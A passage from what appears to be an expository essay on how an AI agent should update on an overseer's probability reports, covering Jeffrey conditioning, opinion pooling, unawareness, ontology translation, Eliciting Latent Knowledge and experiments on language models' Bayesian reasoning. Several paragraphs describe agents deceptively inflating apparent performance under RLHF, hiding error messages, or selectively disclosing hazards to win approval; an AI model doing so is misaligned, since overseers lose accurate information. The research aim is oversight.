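With geometric pooling, the change in categories reverses the decision. Splitting loss into more possibilities lowers its pooled probability unless both parties split it in the same proportions. With multiplicative pooling, splitting lowers the probability even then. Designers could therefore make an agent bolder just by listing more ways to lose data, or more cautious by listing more ways for a change to go well.

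### When a coarse message is enough

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) examine when someone can safely update on a coarse message using only their original possibilities, without expanding them to include what the speaker would have said in each case.

One example is the three-prisoners puzzle. A jailer will execute two of three prisoners, a, b and c. Prisoner a asks him to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says b. If prisoner a merely rules out b's survival, his own chance of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But it would have fallen just as far if the jailer had said c, so either answer would reassure him.

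Conditioning in the smaller space on a message is correct only if the message was equally probable under every possibility it leaves open. Statisticians call this coarsening at random. If c is the survivor, the jailer has to say b. If a is the survivor, he can say either name, so the condition holds for the answer b only if he would always say b then. But in that case an answer of c would show that b is the survivor, and conditioning on that answer in the smaller space would be wrong.

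Grünwald and Halpern prove that Jeffrey's rule is correct under a generalised form of this condition. Here it requires the auditor to be just as likely to report 0.40 when the script causes a loss as when the permissions do. That could be true if she knows only how often changes lose data, but it is rarely true once she has examined a particular change, because most checks detect some faults better than others. Grünwald and Halpern also conclude that the condition for ordinary conditioning seldom holds.

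### Taking back a mistaken report

Jeffrey's rule is called rigid because it does not change any probabilities conditional on the cells of the partition. In *The Art of Learning*, Konek sets out two objections to the rule, one from David Christensen and one from Jonathan Weisberg.

Weisberg objects that an agent following rigid rules can't take account of a later discovery that the evidence was misleading. In Konek's example, a man's left arm tingles and he fears a heart attack. A stranger then points out that he has been leaning on his elbow for an hour. Before the tingling, leaning on his elbow had no bearing on whether he was having a heart attack, but now it should reassure him. Jeffrey's rule doesn't allow this, because if leaning was irrelevant beforehand, it was equally probable with and without a heart attack. The rule leaves both of those probabilities unchanged, so leaning is still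 irrelevant afterwards.

An agent has the same difficulty when an auditor makes a mistake. Suppose again that the agent is 95% sure that the auditor examined the right script, and that her report raises its credence in data loss from 0.10 to 0.385. The agent applies Jeffrey's rule to loss and no loss, then learns that she examined the wrong script. Before the report, which script she examined was independent of whether data would be lost. Jeffrey's rule preserves that independence, so the agent's credence stays at 0.385 when it should return to 0.10.

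Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails. With a suitable partition, later discoveries have the right effect. In the auditor's case, a suitable partition has four cells:

| | Loss | No loss |
|---|---|---|
| She examined the right script | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| She examined the wrong script | 0.005 | 0.045 |

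If the agent learns that she had the wrong script, only the bottom row remains, and the agent's credence in loss returns to 0.10. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) offers the narrower defence that updating a single proposition doesn't require rigidity across the whole distribution.

Wagner's answer works for mistakes the agent has thought of. But Konek argues that almost every learning experience creates a new way for a later discovery to undermine it. The auditor might have read an old log, misunderstood the question or copied down the wrong number. If every such possibility needs its own cells, the partition grows into a detailed model of the auditor, and Jeffrey's rule was supposed to make such a model unnecessary.

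Christensen objects that Jeffrey's rule takes the new probabilities as given, although how far an experience should move someone depends on their background beliefs. In the aggregation paradox, for example, the agent's view of the causes determines whether the trial error should take it to 0.27 or 0.625, and the rule applies only after the agent has settled on a figure. Jeffrey accepted this limit. He thought turning experience into sensible probabilities was a skill people learn in particular fields, outside the scope of a general theory. An AI agent might also learn such a skill in training, but its developers would then have to test the skill separately.

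Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, argues that neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule covers evidence whose meaning depends on which theory is true, and proposes a new rule that does. Konek's rule builds in the dependence on background beliefs and is equivalent to a restricted form of conditioning in a larger space.

### Updates that depend on how the news arrived

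In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) extends the complaint about rigidity to ordinary conditioning. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and an observer learns that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. In every row below, the observer becomes certain of this same statement but learns it in a different way.

| How the observer learns it | Al's is heads | Both Al's and Betty's are heads | All three are heads |
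|---|---|---|---|
| A sign denies that neither landed heads | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| One coin, which could be either's, is visibly heads | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two glimpses of heads, perhaps of the same coin | 7/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

In the second row, the visible coin has a one-half chance of being Al's. If it isn't, his coin still has an even chance of being heads, so the probability that his landed heads is 1/2 + 1/4. The third row applies if each coin has a 3/4 chance of being among those glimpsed. Conditioning on the bare statement "Al's or Betty's landed heads" gives only the first row.

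Yablo proposes a rule called active conditioning, which averages over what the observer might have been shown:

new credence in H = sum over possible findings of (new probability of having been shown that finding × old credence in H, given having been shown it).

Suppose an auditor says only that a change will certainly destroy data. The agent knows that she reads scripts closely and seldom checks permissions, so it thinks there is a 0.7 probability that she saw a script fault and a 0.3 probability that she saw a permissions error. It then adopts those probabilities as its credences in the two causes. If it had conditioned only on the data being lost, its credences would have been 0.2 for a script fault and 0.8 for a permissions error.

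On Yablo's account, even the wording of a message can affect how its recipient should update. A patient gives a probability of 0.5 to their ankle being broken and, independently, 0.5 to its being sprained. A doctor then says that it is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to "sprained", yet the patient's credence in a break should rise, perhaps to 0.75, because the doctor may have seen signs of one.

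The standard reply is that the patient's evidence includes the doctor's choice of words, and that the observer of the coins has learned more than the bare statement. Conditioning on "the coin on the left landed heads" gives the figures in the second row. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this reply, but objects that the full evidence is often too complicated for anyone to state or to have assigned probabilities to in advance.

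In the auditor's case, the two approaches can be translated into each other. An orthodox agent also gets 0.7 for the script if it assumes she is about nine times as likely to give this warning when the script is faulty as when the permissions are wrong. Yablo's version requires a guess about the basis for one report, which is easier to supply than the detection rates the orthodox version requires, but developers can check those rates against her record.

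### A finer report

An auditor may also distinguish more possibilities than the agent does. Suppose the agent tracks only loss and no loss, and she reports on all three of her cells. If she gives the probability of each cell, the agent can add her probabilities for the two kinds of loss and get 0.40. But if she gives the probability of the error in each cell, the agent has to take a weighted average of the figures for the two causes of loss. With equal weights, its probability of loss rises from 0.10 to 0.505. With her weights it rises to 0.585, and with weights of 0.2 for the script and 0.8 for the permissions it rises to 0.386.

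The agent needs to keep the weights after using them. A trial error raises the script's weight from 0.2 to 0.53, so a second, independent error would have a ratio of 9.5 instead of 5.67. An agent that remembered only its total credence in loss couldn't calculate the new ratio.

A report can also give only the relative probabilities of possibilities within one category. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a soldier named Judy Benjamin is lost. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters radios her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in a particular one of its two areas, and then the radio fails.

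Intuitively, this shouldn't change her credence in being in Red territory. But minimising relative entropy, a well-known method, lowers it. The method picks the distribution closest to her old one among those that fit the message. A new split within Red territory counts as a smaller change if Red territory is less probable, so the method shifts some probability to Blue.

The same method, minimising relative entropy, could make a database agent reckless. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.05 that the script will cause data loss, 0.20 that the permissions will, and 0.75 that no data will be lost. It is holding back because of the 0.25 total credence in loss. The auditor then says that if data goes missing, the odds are 3:1 that the script is responsible. The method lowers the agent's credence in loss to 0.14, and the agent goes ahead, although the auditor said nothing about how likely a loss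 is. Grünwald and Halpern show that, except in essentially trivial cases, the method doesn't match conditioning in any larger space that includes what the speaker might have said.

### Categories that cut across each other

Sometimes neither party's categories fit inside the other's. Suppose the auditor classifies changes by whether they cause an incident, meaning a disruption that users notice. Some losses go unnoticed, and some incidents, such as outages, lose no data. The agent understands what an incident is and has these credences:

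| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty script | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Wrong permissions | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| No loss | 0.045 | 0.855 |

The agent's probability of an incident is 0.087, and the auditor reports 0.50. If the agent adopts her figure and uses Jeffrey's rule on the two columns, its credence in loss rises to 0.27, so it holds back. But she may have reported 0.50 because she saw signs of an outage that loses no data. If the agent raises only the cell for incidents without loss until the first column sums to 0.50, its credence in loss falls to 0.055, and it goes ahead. If she instead saw a fault in the script that users would notice, raising only the cell for incidents with loss gives a credence in loss of 0.51.

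These six cells are the common refinement of the two sets of categories, which is the coarsest partition from which both parties can rebuild their own categories. If she gives evidence for each cell, the ambiguity disappears.

A common refinement is demanding for an overseer, because she has to judge combinations that she may never have considered separately. It can also be far too large to list. Grünwald and Halpern describe a computer system that tracks which of 100 people have a disease, which gives it 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities to consider. In practice, the parties need to split a cell only if the overseer's evidence favours one part of it over another and the agent's decision depends on the difference.

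### Reporting evidence cell by cell

If the auditor can use the agent's categories, she can report likelihood ratios instead of a probability. The error in her trial is 15 times as probable under a faulty script as under no loss, and 3.3 times as probable under wrong permissions as under no loss. With these two ratios, the agent can update to exactly 0.386 and get the right probability for each cause. The auditor doesn't have to reveal her prior or know the agent's.

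She does have to consider each cause separately and set aside how common she thinks it is, which is unfamiliar to someone used to giving overall risks. She must also be able to treat each cell as uniform, or her figure for it will still depend on how common she thinks the different cases within it are. Suppose wrong permissions can be too broad or too narrow. The error occurs in 2% of trials with the first kind and 38% with the second, and she thinks the two kinds are equally common, so she gave 20%. If the agent thinks that 90% of wrong permissions are too broad, it should use 5.6% instead, and its credence in loss should be 0.29, not 0.386.

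Cells can always be split further, but an agent often doesn't need exact ratios. If the auditor says only that every kind of loss makes her finding at least three times as probable as no loss does, the agent's credence in loss should be at least 0.25. That is enough for it to hold back, whatever it thinks about the causes.

### Pooling the basic events first

In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, Dietrich and List (2017) suggest that a group should first pool its probabilities for certain basic events, called premises, and then use the results to constrain its other probabilities. For instance, to find the probability of rain or heat, a group would pool its opinions about rain and about heat, and then estimate how the two are correlated.

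Averaging the premises rather than the conclusion can change the agent's decision even when both parties agree on the conclusion. Suppose data goes missing only if the script is faulty and the tests miss the fault, and both parties treat these as independent. The agent gives a faulty script a probability of 0.125 and a missed fault 0.8, while the auditor gives them 0.8 and 0.125. Both therefore put the probability of loss at 0.10, and averaging those two figures would let the change go ahead. Averaging the premises gives 0.4625 for each and a probability of loss of 0.214, so the agent holds back. Dietrich and List describe such a consensus as possibly spurious, because the parties may agree on the conclusion without agreeing on the reasons for it. If the auditor is right about the script and the agent is right about the tests, the probability of loss is 0.64.

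The method requires the overseer to report on each premise and on how the premises are related. It also requires both parties to agree on what the premises are. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal criterion determines this. One could start with a language in which "incident" is basic and construct "loss" from it, or do the reverse.

Their theorems also narrow the choice of pooling rule. Suppose there are at least three premises, not counting their negations, and they don't all form a single chain in which each implies the next. Suppose also that the pooled probability of each premise depends only on the members' probabilities for that premise, and that the group keeps any certainty all its members share. Then each pooled probability must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with the same weights for every premise. Premise-based pooling of this kind therefore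 has the same conflict between averaging and conditioning that Bradley found.

### Conditioning in a finer space

*Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) considers updates in which the agent can't state what it has learned. Such an update might still match ordinary conditioning in a finer space of possibilities, which may include propositions the agent has no concepts for. Huttegger proves that this is possible exactly when the agent's prior is a weighted average of its possible posteriors. The result extends earlier work by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell.

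This test requires very little of the auditor, because designers only have to list the reports she might give and the credences the agent would adopt after each. Like conservation of expected evidence, it rules out an agent that starts with a credence of 0.10 and copies the reports of an auditor who never reports less than 0.25.

But the test doesn't detect the mistake in the main example. If the trial had gone well, the auditor would have reported 0.013 instead of 0.40. An agent that divided out her prior odds for loss and then used Jeffrey's rule would end at 0.585 after a report of 0.40 and at 0.028 after a report of 0.013. This faulty method passes because the agent's prior, for loss and for each cause, is a weighted average of the two outcomes, with a weight of 0.13 on the report of 0.40. The correct probability of that report under the agent's prior is 0.088. Comparing 0.13 with 0.088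 would expose the mistake, but calculating 0.088 requires the probability of the error under each cause, which the agent didn't have. Huttegger regards the test as at most a necessary condition for genuine learning.

According to a related result in the same paper, two parties could have started from a common prior unless there is a bet that one would favour and the other would reject, whatever each of them learned. In the main example, the agent's credence in a loss from wrong permissions ends up at 0.182 or 0.070, depending on how the trial goes, and the auditor's ends up at 0.021 or 0.009. A bet that costs 0.05 and pays 1 if wrong permissions cause a loss would always look good to the agent and bad to the auditor, so they can't have had a common prior. For loss as a whole, the agent ends up at 0.386 or 0.072 and the auditor at 0.40 or 0.013, and no such bet exists. An agent that compared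 only their probabilities of loss could wrongly conclude that the two might share a prior and that exchanging estimates would settle their disagreement.

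## When one model lacks possibilities or concepts the other has

The agent and the auditor could build a common refinement because each understood the other's categories, but this doesn't work if one of them has no representation of what the other is describing. Suppose the auditor warns the agent about a restore job, an automatic process that copies yesterday's data back over the table every night. The agent still distinguishes only its original three possibilities, none of which covers a restore job.

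### Why Bayes' rule cannot supply the missing probability

Being unaware of a possibility is different from considering it improbable. Under Bayes' rule, strong enough evidence can raise a tiny prior to a high probability, but a prior of zero stays at zero. If the agent never assigned a prior, the rule can't be applied. Roussos gives the example of someone who opens a weather app and sees, to their complete surprise, a 30% chance of a hurricane in London. To condition on this report, they would already need a credence in a London hurricane and a credence that the app would report one.

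Conditioning can also make an unaware agent confident of the wrong cause. Suppose a trial on a copy of the database leaves the table with yesterday's contents. The agent expects this in 1 in 10,000 trials if the script is faulty, 1 in 1,000 if the permissions are wrong and 1 in 100,000 if there will be no loss. Bayes' rule then raises its credence in wrong permissions from 0.08 to 0.88, because that explanation, though poor, fits the result better than the others it considers. Repeating the trial and getting the same result would raise its credence further.

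The agent could notice that it had given this result an overall probability of only about 1 in 11,000, but this wouldn't prove that a hypothesis is missing, because any sufficiently detailed log is improbable in advance.

### Making room for a new possibility

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) propose a rule for an agent whose list of possibilities grows. The new possibility takes some probability from the old ones, which keep their ratios to each other. If the auditor assigns a probability of 0.30 to the restore job destroying data, and the agent accepts this, the other three possibilities share the remaining 0.70.

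| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty script | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Wrong permissions | 0.08 | 0.056 |
| Restore job | none | 0.30 |
| No loss | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The agent's credence in loss rises to 0.37, so it holds back. The rule gets its name because, if the agent later rules out the restore job, ordinary conditioning divides the other credences by 0.70 and returns them to their old values.

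Karni and Vierø derive their rule from assumptions about choice, including that discovering new acts doesn't change how a person ranks lotteries with known odds. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the 0.30 has to come from somewhere else.

Roussos extends deference to unfamiliar propositions. The agent first adds the new proposition to its model, then adopts the expert's probability for it and keeps the ratios between its old probabilities. For example, if the agent gave rain and sunshine 0.5 each and the expert then gives a hurricane 0.30, the agent ends up with 0.35 for rain, 0.35 for sunshine and 0.30 for a hurricane.

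This gives a complete answer when the new possibility lies outside the old list, but it may not when the report splits possibilities already on the list. Suppose the auditor says there is a 0.30 probability that the change will run at peak load, which the agent had never considered. If the agent's credence in loss stays at 0.10, its credence in loss given peak load could be anything from 0 to 0.33, so it doesn't know whether to go ahead if the change will run at peak load. Roussos accepts a range of credences in such cases, and a further report on how peak load affects losses would narrow it.

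Adopting the auditor's number also gives her a lot of influence. If she names three unfamiliar hazards and gives each a probability of 0.05, the agent's credence in loss rises from 0.10 to 0.235, which is enough to stop the change. The agent has no estimates of its own for these hazards to weigh against hers. Her influence is useful if she has found real dangers, but an auditor who lists every danger she can imagine, with a cautious figure for each, could stop almost any change.

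### When the old ratios should change

The ratio rule is an attempt to extend the Bayesian idea that people should leave alone any credence that new information doesn't directly affect. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson ask whether this idea still works when someone becomes aware of something new. They conclude that the rule is compelling only under the assumptions its advocates introduce, and give informal counterexamples.

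The database agent could face a similar case. Suppose it considered script faults and permission errors equally likely until it saw in a log that an unfamiliar account had written to the table. It judged this entry four times as probable if the permissions were wrong as if the script was faulty, which made the ratio 1:4. The auditor now explains that the restore job uses that account every night. The entry is therefore no longer evidence of wrong permissions, and the ratio should return to 1:1, whereas reverse Bayesianism would keep it at 1:4.

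Steele and Stefánsson argue that growing awareness blurs the boundary between old and new commitments, so there is no general notion of a conservative change. This weakens the defence that the agent has learned two things, a new possibility and a fact about the log, and that the ratio rule covers only the first. That defence would work if the agent could always separate the two, but the agent's old ratio depended on an unstated assumption about who could have written to the table.

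A discovery can also rule out an old possibility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the original model to allow for this. For example, the auditor's explanation of the restore job might also show that permissions can't cause a loss on this system. The agent would then give permissions a probability of zero and divide the remaining 0.70 between the script and no loss, which makes its credence in loss 0.315.

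It can also be hard to tell which possibilities the agent's old probabilities already covered. Suppose the auditor says only that the restore job causes three fifths of all losses. If the agent's 0.10 for loss covered just the two causes it knew about, the restore job is a new possibility. Keeping the ratios between the old probabilities then gives the job 0.13 and raises the total for loss to 0.217, so the agent holds back. But if the 0.10 came from a record of 10 losses in 100 changes, the restore job probably caused some of those losses. The total should then stay at 0.10, with 0.06 of it assigned to the job, and the agent goes ahead.

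Roussos's *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024) proposes handling this in two stages, in response to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. The agent first works out how its set of possibilities has changed and only then extends its credences to the new set. On this view, a rule such as reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage and can't be properly stated until someone has a theory of the first. In the database case, the agent needs to ask the auditor whether past loss figures include losses from the restore job, because it can't infer this from her probability for the job.

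### Reserving probability for the unknown

An agent could prepare for such surprises with a catch-all, the hypothesis that something not on its list will happen. If the agent later hears of the restore job, it can divide the catch-all into the restore job and everything else. The agent already has a probability for the catch-all, so evidence can raise that probability in the ordinary way.

To update its credence in the catch-all, though, the agent has to estimate how probable the evidence would be if something unknown were going on. Suppose its credence in the catch-all is 0.01 before the trial in which the table reverts to yesterday's contents. If it estimates that an unknown cause would produce this result 1% of the time, its credence rises to 0.53. If it estimates 0.1%, its credence rises only to 0.10. The agent has little basis for choosing between these estimates, since it doesn't know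 what the cause would be.

Deciding what to do also requires a value for the unknown outcome. With 0.05 set aside for the catch-all and the other credences scaled down to match, the expected value of going ahead is

0.475 + 0.05u,

where u is the value of whatever the catch-all turns out to be. The agent holds back only if u is below −9.5, which is more than twice as bad as an ordinary data loss. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to cover this kind of choice. A person in their model has beliefs about the likelihood of discovering unknown consequences and assigns a utility to them, although those consequences are unimaginable and may not exist. The theory represents these attitudes as they appear in the person's choices. It doesn't tell a developer what value to give u, and an overseer may be in a better position than the agent to set it.

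### When the overseer is unaware

The gap can also be on the other side. Suppose the agent has discovered the restore job and gives it a 0.10 probability of destroying data. The auditor has never heard of it and reports a 0.15 probability of loss from the causes she knows about. Her figure then amounts to a conditional probability, because it assumes that her list is complete. If the agent trusts her about everything on that list, its credence in loss should be

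0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.235,

and it should hold back, although 0.15 would have let it go ahead.

The agent can make this adjustment only if her 0.15 leaves out the restore job. If she based it on how often past changes lost data, her figure already includes the job's effects, even though she doesn't know the cause, so adding 0.10 would count them twice. She may also have seen traces of the job in a log and blamed permissions for them. The agent therefore has to know how she reached her number as well as which possibilities she considered.

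An unaware auditor's approval is also weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the agent gives the restore job a 0.30 probability of destroying data, and the auditor approves the change. If she knew about the job, and would always approve when it was going to leave the data alone but only a tenth of the time when it was going to destroy data, her approval should lower the agent's probability to 0.04. If she has never heard of the job, the probability should stay at 0.30. An agent that wrongly assumes she knows about the job will therefore underestimate the risk.

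Acting on her probabilities, as in policy alignment, doesn't solve the problem, because she has no probabilities for a process she can't represent. The agent would have to invent them for her or ignore the restore job. If it ignored the job, it would run a change that she would probably have stopped if she had understood the danger.

Before acting, the agent should therefore describe the restore job to her, show her the evidence and ask for a new estimate. It can expect her probability to rise, perhaps to 0.235. Her earlier estimate could still have been rational, because conservation of expected evidence constrains only changes a person can anticipate, and she couldn't anticipate learning about something she had never conceived of.

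An agent can't describe everything it represents, so it needs a standard for what to disclose. With the auditor's probability at 0.15, new hazards change the decision if their combined probability is above about 0.06. The agent should consider them together, because ten hazards with a probability of 0.01 each would change the decision even though none would alone. It should also allow for mistakes in its own estimates, and it shouldn't choose what to mention based on the effect it wants. If it described every unfamiliar safeguard and left out unfamiliar dangers, it could win her approval without saying anything false.

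Training can reward an agent for how its behaviour looks to an overseer who sees only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. It proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce policies that deceptively inflate their apparent performance, take excessive trouble to make a good impression, or both. A database agent could do the first by hiding error messages, and the second by spending more time on displays of carefulness than they are worth.

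### Translating between concepts

Disclosure works only if the agent can describe its discovery in terms the auditor understands. A restore job is easy to explain, but a neural network may represent a database through thousands of internal quantities that correspond to no human words, and the auditor's concept of a "corrupted table" may have no obvious counterpart among them. A model's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world.

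In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc studied what happens when an agent replaces its own ontology. The agent's goal may refer to objects in its old model that don't exist in the new one, which leaves the goal undefined. For models with finitely many states, de Blanc looked for a mapping between the old and new states that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. The agent can then use this mapping to translate its old goal into the new model.

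The same idea could help translate an auditor's report. Suppose her model has two states, "healthy" and "corrupted", and a corrupted table stays corrupted until someone repairs it. The agent could look for a group of its own states that behaves this way. But states that behave the same way may not mean the same thing. If her model had two states that turned into each other equally often, swapping them would fit just as well, and the agent couldn't tell which was which. De Blanc defines the problem precisely and suggests a method for small cases, but doesn't show that the result preserves the original concept's meaning.

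*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines what goes wrong when developers try to train a translator. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what the security cameras will show. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the AI might know this when the people watching did not. The developers train a second system, the reporter, to use the AI's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

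The people training a reporter can check its answers only in cases that people understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the AI knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the cameras. Training therefore can't distinguish between the two, although they would give different answers about the picture of the diamond. A database reporter could similarly learn to say whether the auditor would believe that data was lost, instead of whether it was lost. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" examines several training strategies and looks for cases in which each would fail. It doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable, and it leaves the worst case open.

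### When a translation must exist

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) asks when two agents can be sure that a translation exists. Both agents make the same predictions about what they can observe, but they may explain these observations with different latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers without observing them directly. Take two observations, X and Y. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

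- Mediation: once someone knows the latent variable, X gives no further information about Y.
- Redundancy: someone could work out the latent variable from X alone, or from Y alone.

If the auditor's latent variable satisfies mediation and the agent's satisfies redundancy, the agent's variable must be a function of the auditor's. Otherwise, someone who knew the auditor's variable could still be unsure of the agent's. Looking at X would settle the agent's variable, and this would tell them something new about Y, since Y also reveals that variable. Mediation rules that out. If both variables are natural, each can be translated into the other.

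For example, suppose a failing disk makes 20% of a day's changes lose data, instead of the usual 1%. The morning and afternoon logs each cover 1,000 changes. Either log is enough to tell almost certainly whether the disk is failing, because a bad disk causes about 200 losses and a good one about 10. Once you know the state of the disk, the morning's losses don't help you predict the afternoon's. So if the auditor's model predicts the same logs, and its latent variables account for the connection between them, those variables must determine whether the disk is failing, whatever she calls it.

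Wentworth and Lorell prove that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. Other concepts may still be translatable, but this isn't guaranteed without further assumptions. Wentworth and Lorell also give reasons to expect natural latents in practice. A system that can pass only limited information from some observations to its predictions of others will tend to keep only what it needs for those predictions. A system that must work with unreliable inputs will tend to track information that can be recovered from many of them.

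The redundancy condition seriously limits the theorem's use for oversight. A hidden flaw in one script may leave no trace until it destroys the data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the auditor has a matching concept. The theorem also assumes that the two parties already make the same predictions, which an agent at 0.10 and an auditor at 0.40 don't. Watching the same events for long enough might bring their predictions together, as in the merging of opinions. Even then, *Natural Latents* guarantees only that a translation exists in principle, and the agents must still find out which words refer to which latents.

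### Modelling what the overseer believes

An agent may be able to learn from an auditor without translating everything it knows, if it understands what she thinks is happening. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea for learning a person's values from feedback. They describe an AI's behaviour by features that matter to the person. Each feature has an actual strength in a given piece of behaviour and a strength that she believes it has. The two sums that matter are

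- true value = sum over features of (actual strength × her weight for the feature)
- judged value = sum over features of (believed strength × her weight for the feature).

Her feedback reveals only the judged values. If the developers know what she believes, they can use those values to work out her weights and then calculate the true values.

Suppose the auditor compares three changes. Her weights, which the developers don't know, are 1 for speed and −4 for data loss.

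| | Actual features | What she believes | Judged value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | slow, no loss | slow, no loss | 0 | 0 |
| Change B | fast, loss | fast, loss | −3 | −3 |
| Change C | fast, loss | fast, no loss | 1 | −3 |

A system that takes her judgements at face value learns that change C is best. If the developers have a model of her beliefs, they can infer from her judgement of C that she gives speed a weight of 1, and then from her judgement of B that she gives loss a weight of −4. They can therefore tell that, although she praised C, she would have rejected it if she had seen the loss.

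This works only because she noticed the loss in change B. If she never noticed a loss, her judgements would be the same whether she gave losses a weight of −4 or 4. In Lang and Forré's characterisation, this ambiguity disappears when every change to the weights that preserves all her judged values also preserves all the true values. An auditor who misses a hidden flaw can still teach the system that such flaws are bad, as long as she recognises enough of them elsewhere. She doesn't need the concept of a restore job if she has the concept of data loss and the system can tell that the job causes it.

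The developers need to know which features she uses, and both the actual and the believed strength of each one in every piece of behaviour. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with belief model covering. A larger model covers hers if, whatever her weights are, some choice of its own weights reproduces both her judged values and the true values. This is possible exactly when each of her features is a fixed weighted combination of the larger model's features, with the same combination for actual and believed strengths. If the larger model leaves no ambiguity, the developers can fit it to her feedback and recover the true values without identifying her features. But a larger model has more weights to determine, so it may need feedback on more varied behaviour.

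Lang and Forré suggest adapting a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, to mimic the evaluator's beliefs, and taking the larger model from its internal representations. This assumes that those representations contain her concepts in a simple enough form, and that the adapted model makes the same mistakes she does. They describe the proposal as preliminary and didn't test it, and no one appears to have tested it since.

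*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides evidence that people's beliefs about an AI affect their feedback. In its human study, what people believed about an agent's capabilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. In separate simulations, it was often better for evaluators not to assume that the agent would act optimally. Neither experiment tested whether a model of someone's beliefs could recover their values from mistaken feedback.

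A reported probability can depend on beliefs about the agent in the same way. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the agent will skip a backup. She puts the risk of loss at 0.475 if it does and 0.10 if it doesn't, so she reports 0.40. If the agent knows that it will make the backup, the relevant figure is her 0.10, and it can go ahead without rejecting any of her views about databases. But an agent with a wrong model of her beliefs could use the same reasoning to dismiss a sound warning. Before the agent replaces her 0.40 with 0.10, it should tell her that it will make the backup and ask whether her estimate changes.

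## What language models do with other people's probabilities

How a language model responds to an auditor's 0.40 depends on its training, not on a programmed choice among the five answers, so finding out takes an experiment. An ideal experiment would give a model the auditor's track record and her number, record the model's probability before and after, and compare the change with what Bayes' rule requires. Most of the relevant experiments do only part of this. Some show a model a human forecast and then score the model's accuracy. Others measure how far a model's probability shifts after someone voices an opinion without giving a number.

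### Revising by the right amount

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. They asked each model for the probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence if that outcome is true, the probability of the same evidence if it is false, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the first three answers determine the fourth. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a particular culture would accept it.

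The models' fourth answers often had large errors. The typical error was 0.20 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 0.27 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for Mistral 7B. An error of 0.20 could move the database agent from 0.10 to 0.30 and reverse its decision. These are small models, and newer ones have surpassed them. The test also compares each model's answers only with its own other answers, so a model with absurd views about the evidence could still pass.

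*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task where the correct update is known. A model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, learns which one the traveller wanted, and tries again with new flights, for five rounds. An ideal Bayesian that starts by treating all 624 possible travellers as equally likely picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Google's Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely better than guessing. The best model tested, Meta's Llama 3 70B, rose from 45% to 58%.

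They then trained three of the smaller models to imitate the ideal Bayesian, including its wrong guesses. This raised Gemma's final accuracy to 76%, compared with 61% when they trained it on the correct answers. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping. Imitating an uncertain teacher seems to work better because the correct answer in an early round depends on facts about the traveller that no one could have inferred yet.

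A model could learn to make the right choices without learning to reason in a Bayesian way. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this happened in Qiu and colleagues' models. The researchers could read estimates of the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of the Bayesian-trained Gemma, and these were closer to the ideal Bayesian's than the estimates in the version trained on correct answers. Inserting a particular prior about the traveller changed the recommendations, though only to some extent. Copying the Bayesian-trained Gemma's estimates into the other version improved its choices, but they were still worse than the Bayesian-trained Gemma's. This means the training had changed both the estimates and how well the model used them.

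The evidence in this task was a traveller's choices, which are much easier to interpret than an auditor's probability. The same kind of training could in principle teach a model to respond to auditors, but developers would first have to build an ideal Bayesian for it to imitate, and that ideal Bayesian would need a model of the overseer.

### Who the claim comes from

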